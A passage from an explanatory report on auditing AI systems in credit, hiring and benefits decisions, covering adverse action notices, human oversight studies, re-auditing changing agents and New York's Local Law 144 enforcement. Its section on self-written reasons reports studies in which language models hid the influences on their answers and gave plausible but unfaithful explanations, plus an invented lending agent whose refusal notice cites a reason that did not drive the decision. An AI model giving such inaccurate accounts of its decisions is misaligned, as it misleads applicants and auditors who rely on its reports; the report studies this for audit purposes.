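That is good evidence that lenders had left avoidable disparities in their models, at least where examiners looked. It also shows the value of access, since the examiners could rebuild the models instead of only comparing their outputs. But they were applying the old Regulation B, and after July 2026 a CFPB examiner can no longer use the regulation to demand the same search.

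Massachusetts has continued to use state law. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. According to the state, Earnest's model used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college, which disproportionately penalised Black and Hispanic applicants, and the company had not tested its models for such effects. A separate rule automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders. The state also alleged that some refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models, document how it governs them and report to the attorney general.

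A lender can delete a factor such as a college's default rate from a scorecard, but an agent may read the college's name on a bank statement or find it with a web search. To look for a less discriminatory alternative, the lender would change the agent's configuration by hiding the college, restricting the agent's searches, rewriting its instructions or using another model. Each change is easy to make but slower to test, because every version needs enough runs to distinguish a real improvement from the agent's ordinary variation. The lender should choose a limited set of versions in advance and confirm the best one on new applications, since it may have performed best by chance.

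### What confidential examinations leave unknown

The CFPB's January 2025 report did not name the lenders, give the size of the gaps or say how many models examiners had reviewed. Readers could not tell whether the problems were typical or whether the lenders later fixed them. Confidentiality makes it impossible to calculate a compliance rate for bank supervision, just as null compliance does for New York's hiring law. The public knows much more about Upstart, but Upstart volunteered for monitoring, and companies that volunteer may differ from those that don't.

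A good argument for some secrecy is that banks give examiners records and code that they would fight to keep from a competitor, while New York's auditors often fail to get comparable access. Regulators could still publish, without naming lenders, how many models they examined, how many had a disparity, how many lenders had looked for an alternative and how many changed their model. For small business loans, however, a May 2026 CFPB rule dropped loan prices and reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

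### Reasons computed from a score

An adverse action notice is different because the person affected sees it. Regulation B requires a lender to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or to tell applicants they can ask for them. Under the bureau's official commentary, the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered. "You did not reach our minimum score" is too vague. The duty also applies when the lender buys the score from another company, so a US lender could not leave the explanation to a firm like SCHUFA.

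Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with a pass mark of 200 and refuses an applicant who scores 155. The lender can calculate the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants. The commentary accepts either comparison.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, those who just passed | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
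|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 30 | 60 | −30 | 50 | −20 |
| Share of card limits used | 22 | 40 | −18 | 45 | −23 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 45 | −5 | 62 | −22 |
| Debt compared with income | 33 | 35 | −2 | 37 | −4 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 22 | +8 | 23 | +7 |
| Total | 155 | 202 | −47 | 217 | −62 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost the most points for missed payments and heavy card use. When the comparison is with all applicants, the biggest loss is for heavy card use, followed by a short credit history. Both pairs of reasons are accurate, but a lender free to switch methods between applicants could choose the more convenient explanation each time. An auditor should check that the lender uses the same method for every applicant, then recalculate the reasons for a sample of notices.

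The scorecard also shows that a true reason may not be enough on its own to decide the result. If the applicant's points for missed payments were raised to the average among those who just passed, the score would be 185, still a refusal. Raising the points for card use to that group's average as well would bring the score to 203, a pass.

More complex models need an extra calculation to divide a prediction among their inputs. Methods for doing this differ in how they treat inputs that interact, so they may produce different reasons for the same refusal. In the January 2025 report, CFPB examiners told lenders to validate their methods for selecting reasons, which some had not adequately done. A lender can do this by changing the inputs given as reasons and rerunning the model.

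### Reasons a model writes about itself

A lending agent can write a much better letter than a scorecard can. It might explain that "your income varied considerably over the past six months, which makes the proposed repayments difficult to sustain". But no calculation links this explanation to the decision. The agent generates both the recommendation and the reason as text, so a plausible reason may have little to do with what influenced the recommendation.

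Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects what influenced the model. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations are faithful by adding a hidden influence. They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always A, then asked a new question and had the models reason before answering. The models chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported an answer the hidden influence favored, and only one mentioned the influence.

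Those models were already old when lenders began to consider agents, and newer ones reason at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints to the answer into questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Longer reasoning therefore gave an auditor more to read but did not reliably show what had influenced the answer. Both experiments used artificial clues, so their percentages do not predict how often a lending agent would omit a reason.

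A 2026 experiment is closer to the auditor's problem. For *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions but do not appear in its reasoning. They applied it to hiring, university admissions and loan approval. The search has four steps:

1. A language model reads a set of applications and suggests characteristics that might matter.
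2. It writes versions of each application that differ in one of these characteristics.
3. The researchers run the versions through the model under test, starting with a small sample and adding cases where there seems to be an effect.
4. They keep a characteristic if it changes the decisions significantly and the model does not cite it as a justification.

The search found known biases, including ones related to sex, race and religion. It also found biases the researchers had not specified, such as ones related to the formality of an applicant's writing and fluency in Spanish. This is an important advantage over the name tests in the previous section, which can find only the differences an auditor thought to include. But the method depends on what the first model suggests, and rewriting an application to change its formality may change other things too.

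Such an omission is a legal problem as well as a technical one. If informal writing was a principal reason for a refusal and the notice mentions only irregular income, the lender has not given the applicant the actual reason. Roy and colleagues found a similar mismatch in résumé screening. A lender therefore can't meet its duty just by asking the agent to explain its decision.

### Changing the fact that the notice cites

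An auditor can check a stated reason by correcting the problem it names and seeing whether the decision changes. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) applied this idea by changing individual facts in questions, measuring the effect on a model's answers and comparing it with what the model's explanations implied. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and in medical questions some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

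For a lending agent, the auditor would first use the log to confirm that the cited fact is true and that the agent saw it. The auditor can't tell from the log how much the fact affected the decision, so the next step would be to hold the documents and search results fixed and prepare several versions of the applicant's file. In the invented example below, a self-employed applicant receives a refusal that cites irregular income, and the auditor runs each version 40 times.

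| Version of the application | Approved |
|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 40 |
| Same yearly income, paid evenly each month | 4 of 40 |
| Five years at the current address instead of six months | 26 of 40 |
| Both changes | 28 of 40 |

Correcting the income barely affects the decision, and chance could explain the difference between two approvals and four. The address, which the notice does not mention, has a large effect. The notice is misleading because an applicant who spent a year arranging steadier payments would probably be refused again.

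A single run of each version could have suggested the opposite. The auditor also has to keep the edited file consistent. If the summary shows steady income but the attached bank statements do not, the agent may react to the contradiction.

As the scorecard example suggests, when a notice gives two reasons, correcting only one may leave the applicant below the cut-off even though both are true. The auditor should therefore correct them separately and together. If the agent estimates default risk, the auditor should also use that estimate, because it can reveal a change too small to reverse the decision. If correcting every cited reason has no effect, the notice has probably omitted the factors behind the decision.

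Sometimes the agent will refuse the corrected application and give a new reason. It may cite debt once the income is steady, then a short credit history once the debt is gone. The applicant may really have had several weaknesses, or the agent may be justifying a refusal that depends on something it hasn't cited. To tell these apart, the auditor can change facts the agent never cited, such as the applicant's college, neighbourhood and writing style.

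One file is weak evidence about the whole system. An audit of 100 refusals, with four versions of each and 20 runs per version, takes 8,000 runs, which many lenders can afford. It measures the share of cited reasons whose correction makes approval more likely, and a supervisor could compare that share over time. The auditor should choose the refusals at random, because a lender might otherwise supply its clearest cases.

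Lenders can avoid much of this work by using the language model agent only to collect documents and extract figures such as monthly income, and using a scorecard to make the decision and calculate the reasons. The lender would lose some of the agent's ability to consider unusual circumstances, but it could reproduce every refusal. The weak point would be the extraction, because if the agent mistakes a one-off payment for regular income or overlooks an account, the stated reasons will accurately explain a decision based on a wrong number. The notice should therefore include the figures the scorecard used, so that the applicant can correct them.

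## Checking whether human review changes decisions

Employers, agencies and lenders often defend an automated system by saying that a person makes the final decision. Involving a person can also reduce their legal duties. New York's hiring law stops applying once human judgment carries enough weight, and European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills and other official documents on human oversight. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

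An auditor has to find out whether the reviewer changes any decisions. If a caseworker approves whatever the agent recommends, the agent is making the decisions, even if the department's procedures assign them to the caseworker.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will apply to hiring, credit and benefits systems from December 2027. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

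- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider can warn reviewers about the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases they must review in a day.

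### How often people disagree with the computer

Staff in Polish job centres could overrule the computer but rarely did. From 2014 to 2019, software used the answers to 24 questions to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. About a third were in the third profile, which gave access to almost no help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a computed profile at least once, but that counsellors changed only 0.58% of all profiles.

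Agreeing with the software was much easier than disagreeing. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. Counsellors were also short of time. In 2014 each was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average, and the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes. The ministry had intended the profile as advice, but Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* reports that many clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker.

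The 0.58% understates the counsellors' influence, because they could also affect the result by choosing what to enter. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" instead. Staff at the same job centre said they made sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score. An auditor who counted only overrides would miss this influence. The figure also doesn't show how many errors counsellors overlooked, because nobody had established how many profiles were wrong.

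Experiments can avoid that last problem because the researchers control the advice. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates, two white and two non-white, were about equally qualified, and the fifth was unqualified. Participants first chose without advice and then saw simulated AI recommendations. The researchers gave the moderately biased recommendations the same racial preferences they had measured in three language models.

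| Recommendations for high-status jobs | Estimated chance that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% |
| Moderate preference for white candidates | 75% |
| Moderate preference for non-white candidates | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor or unimportant. But since the four main candidates were about equally good, following the advice did not mean choosing someone worse. The experiment shows that biased advice can settle a close choice, but it does not show that people accept obvious mistakes. In 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%), participants made an obvious mistake of their own by choosing the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. The researchers excluded those rounds.

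The University of Washington (2025) reported that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. This result is a weak basis for a training programme, because Wilson and colleagues found an overall pattern but no significant difference in any individual comparison.

These participants were recruited from an online panel, but biased advice has also influenced professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose between applicants in 12 pairs. One group had no advice, a second had advice from a fair model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a model that used both and strongly favored men. The researchers warned the third group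 that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed its model's advice as often as the second group followed the fair model's.

This result suggests that awareness may help less than Article 14's emphasis on it implies. Money may partly explain the result. Participants earned more when the applicants they chose performed well, and the discriminatory model predicted performance more accurately in the researchers' tests. A recruiter whose employer rewards fast or profitable hiring has a similar reason to ignore a warning.

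### Whether oversight rules do harm

Green argues that oversight rules can be worse than having no such rules. Permission to override a system does not help staff who cannot tell when it is wrong. Some overrides do damage, as when US judges detained defendants whom a risk score had recommended for release. The rules also reassure the public about flawed systems and shift the blame for their errors to frontline staff. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, even though by his own account the software was wrong 96% of the time.

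Green would require agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and get public approval, before using a system. That is a good answer to untested oversight, but some forms may pass the test. He cites Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of a child welfare tool's errors.

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, provides better evidence that review can help. Its recruiters contact people about vacancies, and its software recommends 100 candidates for each job. Recruiters can check this list before searching the CV database themselves, or ignore it and only search. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. They divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

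| Group of candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The software's top matches, if Jobindex had contacted them automatically | 0.71 |
| Recommended candidates whom recruiters chose to contact | 0.79 |
| Everyone contacted for those jobs, including people recruiters found themselves | 0.85 |
| People contacted for jobs where recruiters ignored the list | 0.81 |

The first three rows cover the same 37,070 jobs, so the improvement from 0.71 to 0.79 is good evidence that recruiters did more than approve the list. The comparison with the last row is weaker because recruiters chose which lists to check and may have treated easy and difficult jobs differently. The ratios measure gender balance, not whether recruiters contacted the best people. Another limitation is that Kaya works for Jobindex.

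Working conditions probably affect whether reviewers change decisions. For each job, Jobindex recruiters viewed about 106 CVs and contacted 23 people on average, and could find alternatives in a database of over 180,000 CVs. Polish counsellors had five minutes and saw a warning on the screen.

### Four checks on reviewers

An auditor can use four checks to find out how much a particular group of reviewers contributes. Some of them appear in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which lists indicators of effective review for software that AI models write and test.

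1. **Count the overrides and compare them with the system's error rate.** If experienced caseworkers find that 5% of an agent's recommendations are wrong, but reviewers override none, the review isn't working. An override rate of 5% is not proof of success, though, because reviewers may be overriding the wrong cases.
2. **Time the reviews.** The auditor should measure how long a competent person needs to read a file and compare that with the median review. A quick decision on a simple claim may be fine, but nobody can check 30 pages of medical records in 40 seconds.
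3. **Compare decisions made with and without the recommendation.** Suppose the agent recommends refusing 200 claims. One randomly chosen group of caseworkers sees the recommendations and refuses 190. Another sees only the original files and refuses 130. The recommendations then account for about 60 refusals, and a panel of experts should decide which group was right.
4. **Plant known errors.** The auditor puts wrong recommendations among ordinary cases and counts how many the reviewers catch.

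The planted errors should resemble real ones and be about as common, because people may search harder when they expect many errors. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not which cases are tests. The auditor can use copies of closed claims as test cases, but must remove them before anyone sends a letter or a payment.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes the same kind of test for staff at AI developers who check AI agents' work, and notes that nobody has published one for those reviewers.

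### Catching 10 errors out of 50

Suppose an auditor plants 50 wrong recommendations among 1,000 disability claims, and the caseworkers catch 10. Their detection rate is 10 ÷ 50 = 20%. With only 50 errors, the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. A standard formula for the 95% interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the detection rate (0.20), n is the number of planted errors (50), and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 11% to 33%. Even at the upper end, the caseworkers would miss about two thirds of the errors. The formula treats the 50 results as independent, so the auditor should check whether one or two careful caseworkers made most of the catches.

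If the agent makes 1,000 wrong recommendations in 20,000 claims a year and caseworkers catch 20% of them, 800 go uncorrected. The caseworkers may also override correct recommendations. If they do this in 1% of the other 19,000 claims, they add 190 errors. The department then has 990 wrong decisions, only ten fewer than it would have without reviewers. A test of reviewers must therefore include correct recommendations and count how often they wrongly change them.

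### When the agent prepares the file

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the usual models of human oversight assume a person receives a classifier's output. A language model agent may also supply the evidence that the reviewer sees. Suppose the benefits agent fails to open a hospital letter, then writes a clear summary that mentions no recent medical evidence and recommends refusal. A caseworker who reads the summary carefully will find that the recommendation follows from it, and will probably approve the refusal.

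The auditor should therefore plant errors of different kinds and report the detection rate for each kind. In the example above, suppose 25 of the 50 errors were contradictions within the summary and 25 were omissions that a caseworker could find only by checking the original documents. If the caseworkers caught nine contradictions and one omission, they would have detected 36% of the contradictions and 4% of the omissions. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, and reporting only the overall rate of 20% would hide it.

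A caseworker cannot catch every error by reading the original documents. If the agent never asked a claimant for a missing letter, the file contains no sign of the mistake. Only the log would show that the agent detected the gap and did not ask.

A well-written explanation may make reviewers less careful. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks, so it is uncertain how far these findings apply to caseworkers.

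Agents also increase the number of cases each reviewer can be expected to handle. At three minutes each, the supermarket's recruiter needs ten hours to review the 200 summaries. Opening and reviewing every application, at ten minutes each, would take 33 hours. If the chain allows one working day for the task, the auditor already knows that the recruiter will rely on the agent's account of most candidates.

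More review time cannot help with cases that never reach the reviewer, a problem that *Beyond accuracy* (2026) raises about AI in public services. The supermarket's recruiter might catch every error among the top 200 applicants but would still miss every wrongful rejection among the other 1,800. An auditor should plant errors across all the agent's cases and count how many go undetected through the whole process.

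### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can't find a plausible error without something to compare it with. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts for planted wrong figures. It caught none without looking at the sources, 32% when it could look up one figure, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine. These percentages don't measure how well people would do, but a person who sees only the draft has the same difficulty.

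For the check to mean anything, the reviewer of an agent's recommendation needs:

- the original application or claim, with links from each statement in the summary to its source;
- a list of documents the agent did not use, searches that failed and gaps it did not ask about;
- the main evidence against the recommendation;
- the recommendation itself, but only after recording a provisional decision.

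The last item comes from research that Green considers promising. It shows the auditor how often the recommendation changes the reviewer's mind, but only if the reviewer forms the provisional view from the original documents, because the agent's summary may already point to one answer.

Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without hurting their own performance figures. The Polish system required a written reason only when reviewers disagreed, and deployers should not copy this. They could instead ask for a short reason in a random sample of all decisions, including approvals.

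The supermarket should also give its recruiter some of the rejected applications, chosen at random and mixed with the others, with no rankings shown. Suppose the recruiter reads 60 of the 1,800 rejected applications and would have interviewed six of the applicants. That suggests the agent rejected about 180 people the recruiter would have interviewed, although with such a small sample the number could be anywhere from about 85 to 360.

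## Keeping an audit valid as the system changes

Relying on a yearly audit means assuming that the system making decisions months later is still the one the auditor examined. That assumption is fairly safe for a scoring formula that nobody changes between audits. An agent has more parts, and several companies can change them without the employer ever finding out.

### What New York's audits leave out

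Local Law 144 forbids employers from using a tool whose last bias audit is more than a year old. Employers must also publish the date they began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date in 86% of the audits they collected. The audits also lacked version numbers, so when a tool's impact ratios differed between 2023 and 2024, the researchers could not tell whether the tool itself had changed.

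They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. A missing successor does not necessarily mean the employer broke the law. Some employers may have dropped the tool, and the search ended in early November 2024, before an audit from late 2023 was a year old. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the audits they replaced, so an employer could renew its audit without anyone examining the current tool.

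Some employers and auditors posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the previous one. Gerchick and colleagues saved copies as they went, but one report disappeared from its website before they had archived it. They recommend that employers keep old audits online and that every audit include the tool's version number and the period its data covers. For an agent, the vendor's version number would not be enough, because "version 4.2" of a hiring product may run on a different language model this month than last.

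### What can change in an agent

Any part of an agent's configuration can change without anyone calling the result a new system.

| Part | Example of a change | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A newer model replaces the old one | Model provider or vendor |
| Instructions | A new sentence favors recent experience | Vendor or deployer |
| Tools | The agent gains web search | Vendor |
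| Data sources | A licence database stops listing expired licences | Whoever runs the database |
| Memory | The agent stores notes on candidates a recruiter liked | Nobody: it happens through use |
| Thresholds | The recruiter asks for the top 100 instead of the top 200 | Deployer |

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes similar changes to a retailer's hiring tool. The personnel department might lower the cut-off through an ordinary settings page, which can change the risk to applicants even though the code and training data stay the same.

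Earlier experiments show that such changes can change an audit's findings. Name tests gave different results for an older and a newer OpenAI model, and the bias in Amsterdam's welfare model reversed after its developers reweighted it. A before-and-after test of a hiring agent in live use would be better evidence, but vendors have little reason to publish one.

Suppose an employer's agent makes 10,000 decisions a month. An auditor approves it on 1 January, and the vendor replaces the model on 1 April. The audited configuration then makes 30,000 of the year's 120,000 decisions, or 25%. Under New York's law, the employer can still rely on that audit until the end of the year.

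The next audit may miss the problem too if the change comes late in the year. Say the agent always selects 50% of men, but a new model in October lowers women's selection rate from 47.5% to 35%. The impact ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.70. An audit that pools all twelve months reports 0.89, because nine of them come from the old model. The auditor should therefore calculate a separate ratio for each major configuration and give most attention to the configuration still in use.

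### Replaying a past decision

Many of these gaps would matter less if an auditor could rerun last year's applications through last year's system. Bommasani and colleagues could rerun the pymetrics models because the same input always gave the same output. Even so, they got results for only 939 of the 1,000 applicants they sampled, because pymetrics had changed its infrastructure over the years.

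An agent is much harder to replay. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, explains why a model rented over the internet may answer the same question differently even when the user turns off deliberate randomness:

- Computers round numbers during the calculation, and the rounding can differ when the provider processes several requests together.
- Some models use only some of their internal parts for each piece of text, and the selection can vary.
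- The provider may update the system without giving it a new version name.

The agent's surroundings change as well. A web page it consulted may be gone, and a candidate will not answer a chat question in exactly the same words twice. The provider may also have withdrawn the model. A vendor that stores an open-weight model avoids withdrawal and the unannounced updates, but not the other problems.

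Kadaboina's fallback is to record the input, the output, the model's identifier and the time, so an auditor can rerun the step and see how much the new answer differs. Kadaboina concedes that whether such a record would satisfy a regulator is an open legal question.

For the supermarket's hiring agent, the auditor could go further by replaying a single step many times. To test why the agent ranked one woman 640th without asking about her missing dates, the auditor restores everything the agent had read up to that point and runs the next step 50 times. If the agent asks for the dates in 45 runs, she was unlucky. If it asks in five, the agent usually ignores such gaps in applications like hers.

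This takes more than the ordinary logs that a purchase contract should already require. The vendor also has to save:

- a copy of whatever each search or database returned, with a digital fingerprint that reveals later alterations;
- the contents of the agent's memory at the start of the run;
- the model's settings, including those that control randomness;
- what the human reviewer saw and did.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* supports the last item, arguing that logs of inputs, outputs and tool use are not enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from poor delegation or oversight. These fuller logs would contain much personal information, so the vendor would have to restrict access to them and delete them once audits and complaints are over.

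### What the EU AI Act will require

From December 2027, *Article 12* of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. But the article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so hiring vendors will have considerable freedom over what to log.

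According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Flux Point Studios, a technology vendor, notes that deployers have the same minimum and that the system's documentation must be kept for ten years. Six months is too short for a yearly audit, because an auditor who arrives in December might find no logs from before June.

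Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification" rather than every year. The Act defines such a modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, in the preamble, seems to set a lower bar, since it refers to any change that "may affect" compliance.

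In Schnurr's example, a retailer has probably made a substantial modification if it starts using its hiring tool for promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis. It then takes on the provider's duties and has to assess the system itself. Schnurr finds it less clear whether extending the tool to all the retailer's jobs, retraining it on recent applications or adjusting its scoring weights would also count.

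A vendor that replaces the underlying model may not have to reassess the system if it planned for the replacement in the first assessment. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe their plans broadly. A sentence about "regular model upgrades" might cover every model for the next ten years. A plan should count only if it also limits the effects of replacing the model, for example by stating how much the selection rates may change before the vendor must reassess the system.

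The provider usually assesses its own system, so it will usually also be the first to judge whether a change is substantial. An outsider who sees no new assessment after an update cannot tell whether the law required one, a problem similar to null compliance in New York. The Commission is preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

Providers must also follow a written plan for monitoring their systems after sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which delayed the high-risk duties, gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans. The template will be voluntary because the Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a binding one.

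The amendment's exemption for systems already on the market also covers later sales of the same type and model, provided the vendor lawfully sold one unit before the duties start and does not significantly change the design. A private employer's hiring agent could therefore stay exempt indefinitely, and a vendor might postpone a redesign that would reduce bias in order to keep the exemption.

### A procedure for keeping an audit current

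A deployer and its auditor can do better than these rules require. The procedure has four steps.

**1. Recording the configuration.** Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, recommends a "composite version", a single number that covers the model, instructions, tools and data. The number changes whenever any of these changes, and the log entry for every decision includes the current number. If the model provider won't identify the exact model version, the audit report should list that as a gap.

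**2. Decide in advance which changes trigger a new check.** The supermarket and its auditor might agree on these rules:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New layout for the recruiter's screen, with the same content in the same order | Record it |
| Reworded instructions, or a small update to a tool | Rerun the test set before release |
| New model, new kind of data, or a tool that lets the agent do something new | Rerun the test set, and have the auditor repeat the affected parts of the audit |
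| New cut-off | Recalculate the impact ratios from existing rankings |
| New purpose, such as promotions | Carry out a new audit |

A fixed test set should be rerun before each release, and also every month because the provider may change the model without notice. The set should include ordinary applications and pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

Suppose the auditor ran 500 applications through the approved agent twice, and its answer changed on 40 of them (8%). The updated agent gives a different answer from the approved one on 100 (20%), which is 12 percentage points above the approved agent's usual variation. If the agreed limit was five points, the auditor has to investigate, starting with whether the changed answers favor one group.

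Each new version must be compared with the version the auditor approved, not with the one it replaces. Standard Intelligence warns that twenty acceptable changes can together transform a system. If ten updates each change 3% of decisions, none exceeds a five-point limit, but together they could change as many as 30%.

The tests should also cover any system that uses the agent's results. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one program estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the estimate to set its alarms on the ward. An update that makes the first program more accurate could make the second less reliable, even though the second hasn't changed. Similarly, a change in a hiring agent's scores could make a later screening tool with a fixed cut-off less reliable.

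**4. Monitoring outcome rates.** The deployer should compare the groups' selection rates every month and set in advance the difference that triggers an alarm. Suppose the agent handles 5,000 men and 5,000 women a month, and advanced 10.0% of the men and 9.6% of the women at the time of the audit. After an update, it advances 10.0% and 8.2%. The impact ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the z-test used in bias audits gives 3.1. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, yet an alarm triggered only by a ratio below 0.8 would miss it.

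A reasonable alarm threshold is a z of 3 in either direction. The usual 1.96 would cause too many false alarms because the deployer repeats the test every month. If the agent treated both groups equally, monthly tests would produce at least one false alarm in about 46% of years. With a threshold of 3, that falls to about 3%. Testing more groups raises both percentages.

This alarm works poorly for small employers. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply each month and 10% of the men advance, the women's rate would have to fall to about 6.3% to set it off. The employer could combine data from several months with the same configuration, or the vendor could combine data from customers whose configurations match.

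After an alarm, the deployer should rerun the test set. If the results have changed, a change in the agent probably caused the alarm. The deployer should then restore the approved configuration if the old model is still available. If the results are the same, the mix of applicants may have changed, or the live applications may contain something that the test set lacks.

### Cost and the risk of discouraging improvements

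The computing cost is modest. A controlled test with 314 pairs of applications, as in the earlier example, takes 628 runs and costs about $126 at 20 cents a run. Testing ten types of job every month would cost about $15,000 a year. Staff time will probably cost more, because someone has to investigate the alarms and replace test cases that no longer resemble real applications. The auditor should keep some cases secret so that the vendor can't adjust the agent to pass them.

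A more serious objection is that constant re-auditing would discourage improvements. A vendor that finds a biased instruction it could fix in an afternoon might leave it alone if the fix meant paying for a new audit. Employers could end up using older, worse agents that have valid audits. The EU's exemption for unchanged designs shows that rules can create this incentive.

The objection is strong against a rule that requires a full audit after every change, but much weaker against checks that depend on what changed. European product guidance already takes this approach. Schnurr points out that a manufacturer that substantially modifies a product does not have to repeat tests on the parts the modification doesn't affect. The auditor could let the vendor release an urgent fix at once and test it within two weeks, as long as the log records which applicants the agent handled in the meantime.

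New York could adopt the same idea by keeping its one-year limit and adding that an audit lapses earlier if the employer or vendor makes a major change, such as replacing the model, without testing it. The employer would then need to know when its vendor changes the model, so it would have good reason to require notice of updates in the purchase contract.

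## Publishing results and enforcing the duty

An unpublished audit can help a conscientious employer but puts no pressure on the others. To create that pressure, Local Law 144 relies on employers to publish their results and on DCWP to penalise those who don't. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective".

### What the Comptroller found

The Comptroller's staff examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. Because the department relied mainly on complaints, the staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general helpline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The city did not record most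 of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and its website gave no specific instructions for filing such complaints.

Only months earlier, the commissioner at the time had told the City Council that DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) promised to continue an "education-first approach". But a low number is poor evidence that employers are complying if most complaints don't reach DCWP.

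The department reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. One company may account for several of the 17, so the figure does not mean that half of the companies broke the law. The sample is also unusually favorable because it leaves out employers that had posted nothing. The department took the names from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications that identified companies with audits.

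The city's technology office had agreed to advise DCWP on whether a tool was covered and whether an audit was adequate, but the department did not consult that office for the review or use its own "Enforcement Workbook". Mayuga had said that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap. That was a good reason to ask the technology office for help, so it is harder to understand why the department rarely did.

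The Comptroller also found that the law allows DCWP to look for violations without waiting for a complaint. *Null Compliance* had described the department as lacking this power. If the Comptroller is right, the city can already search for missing audits and has mostly chosen not to.

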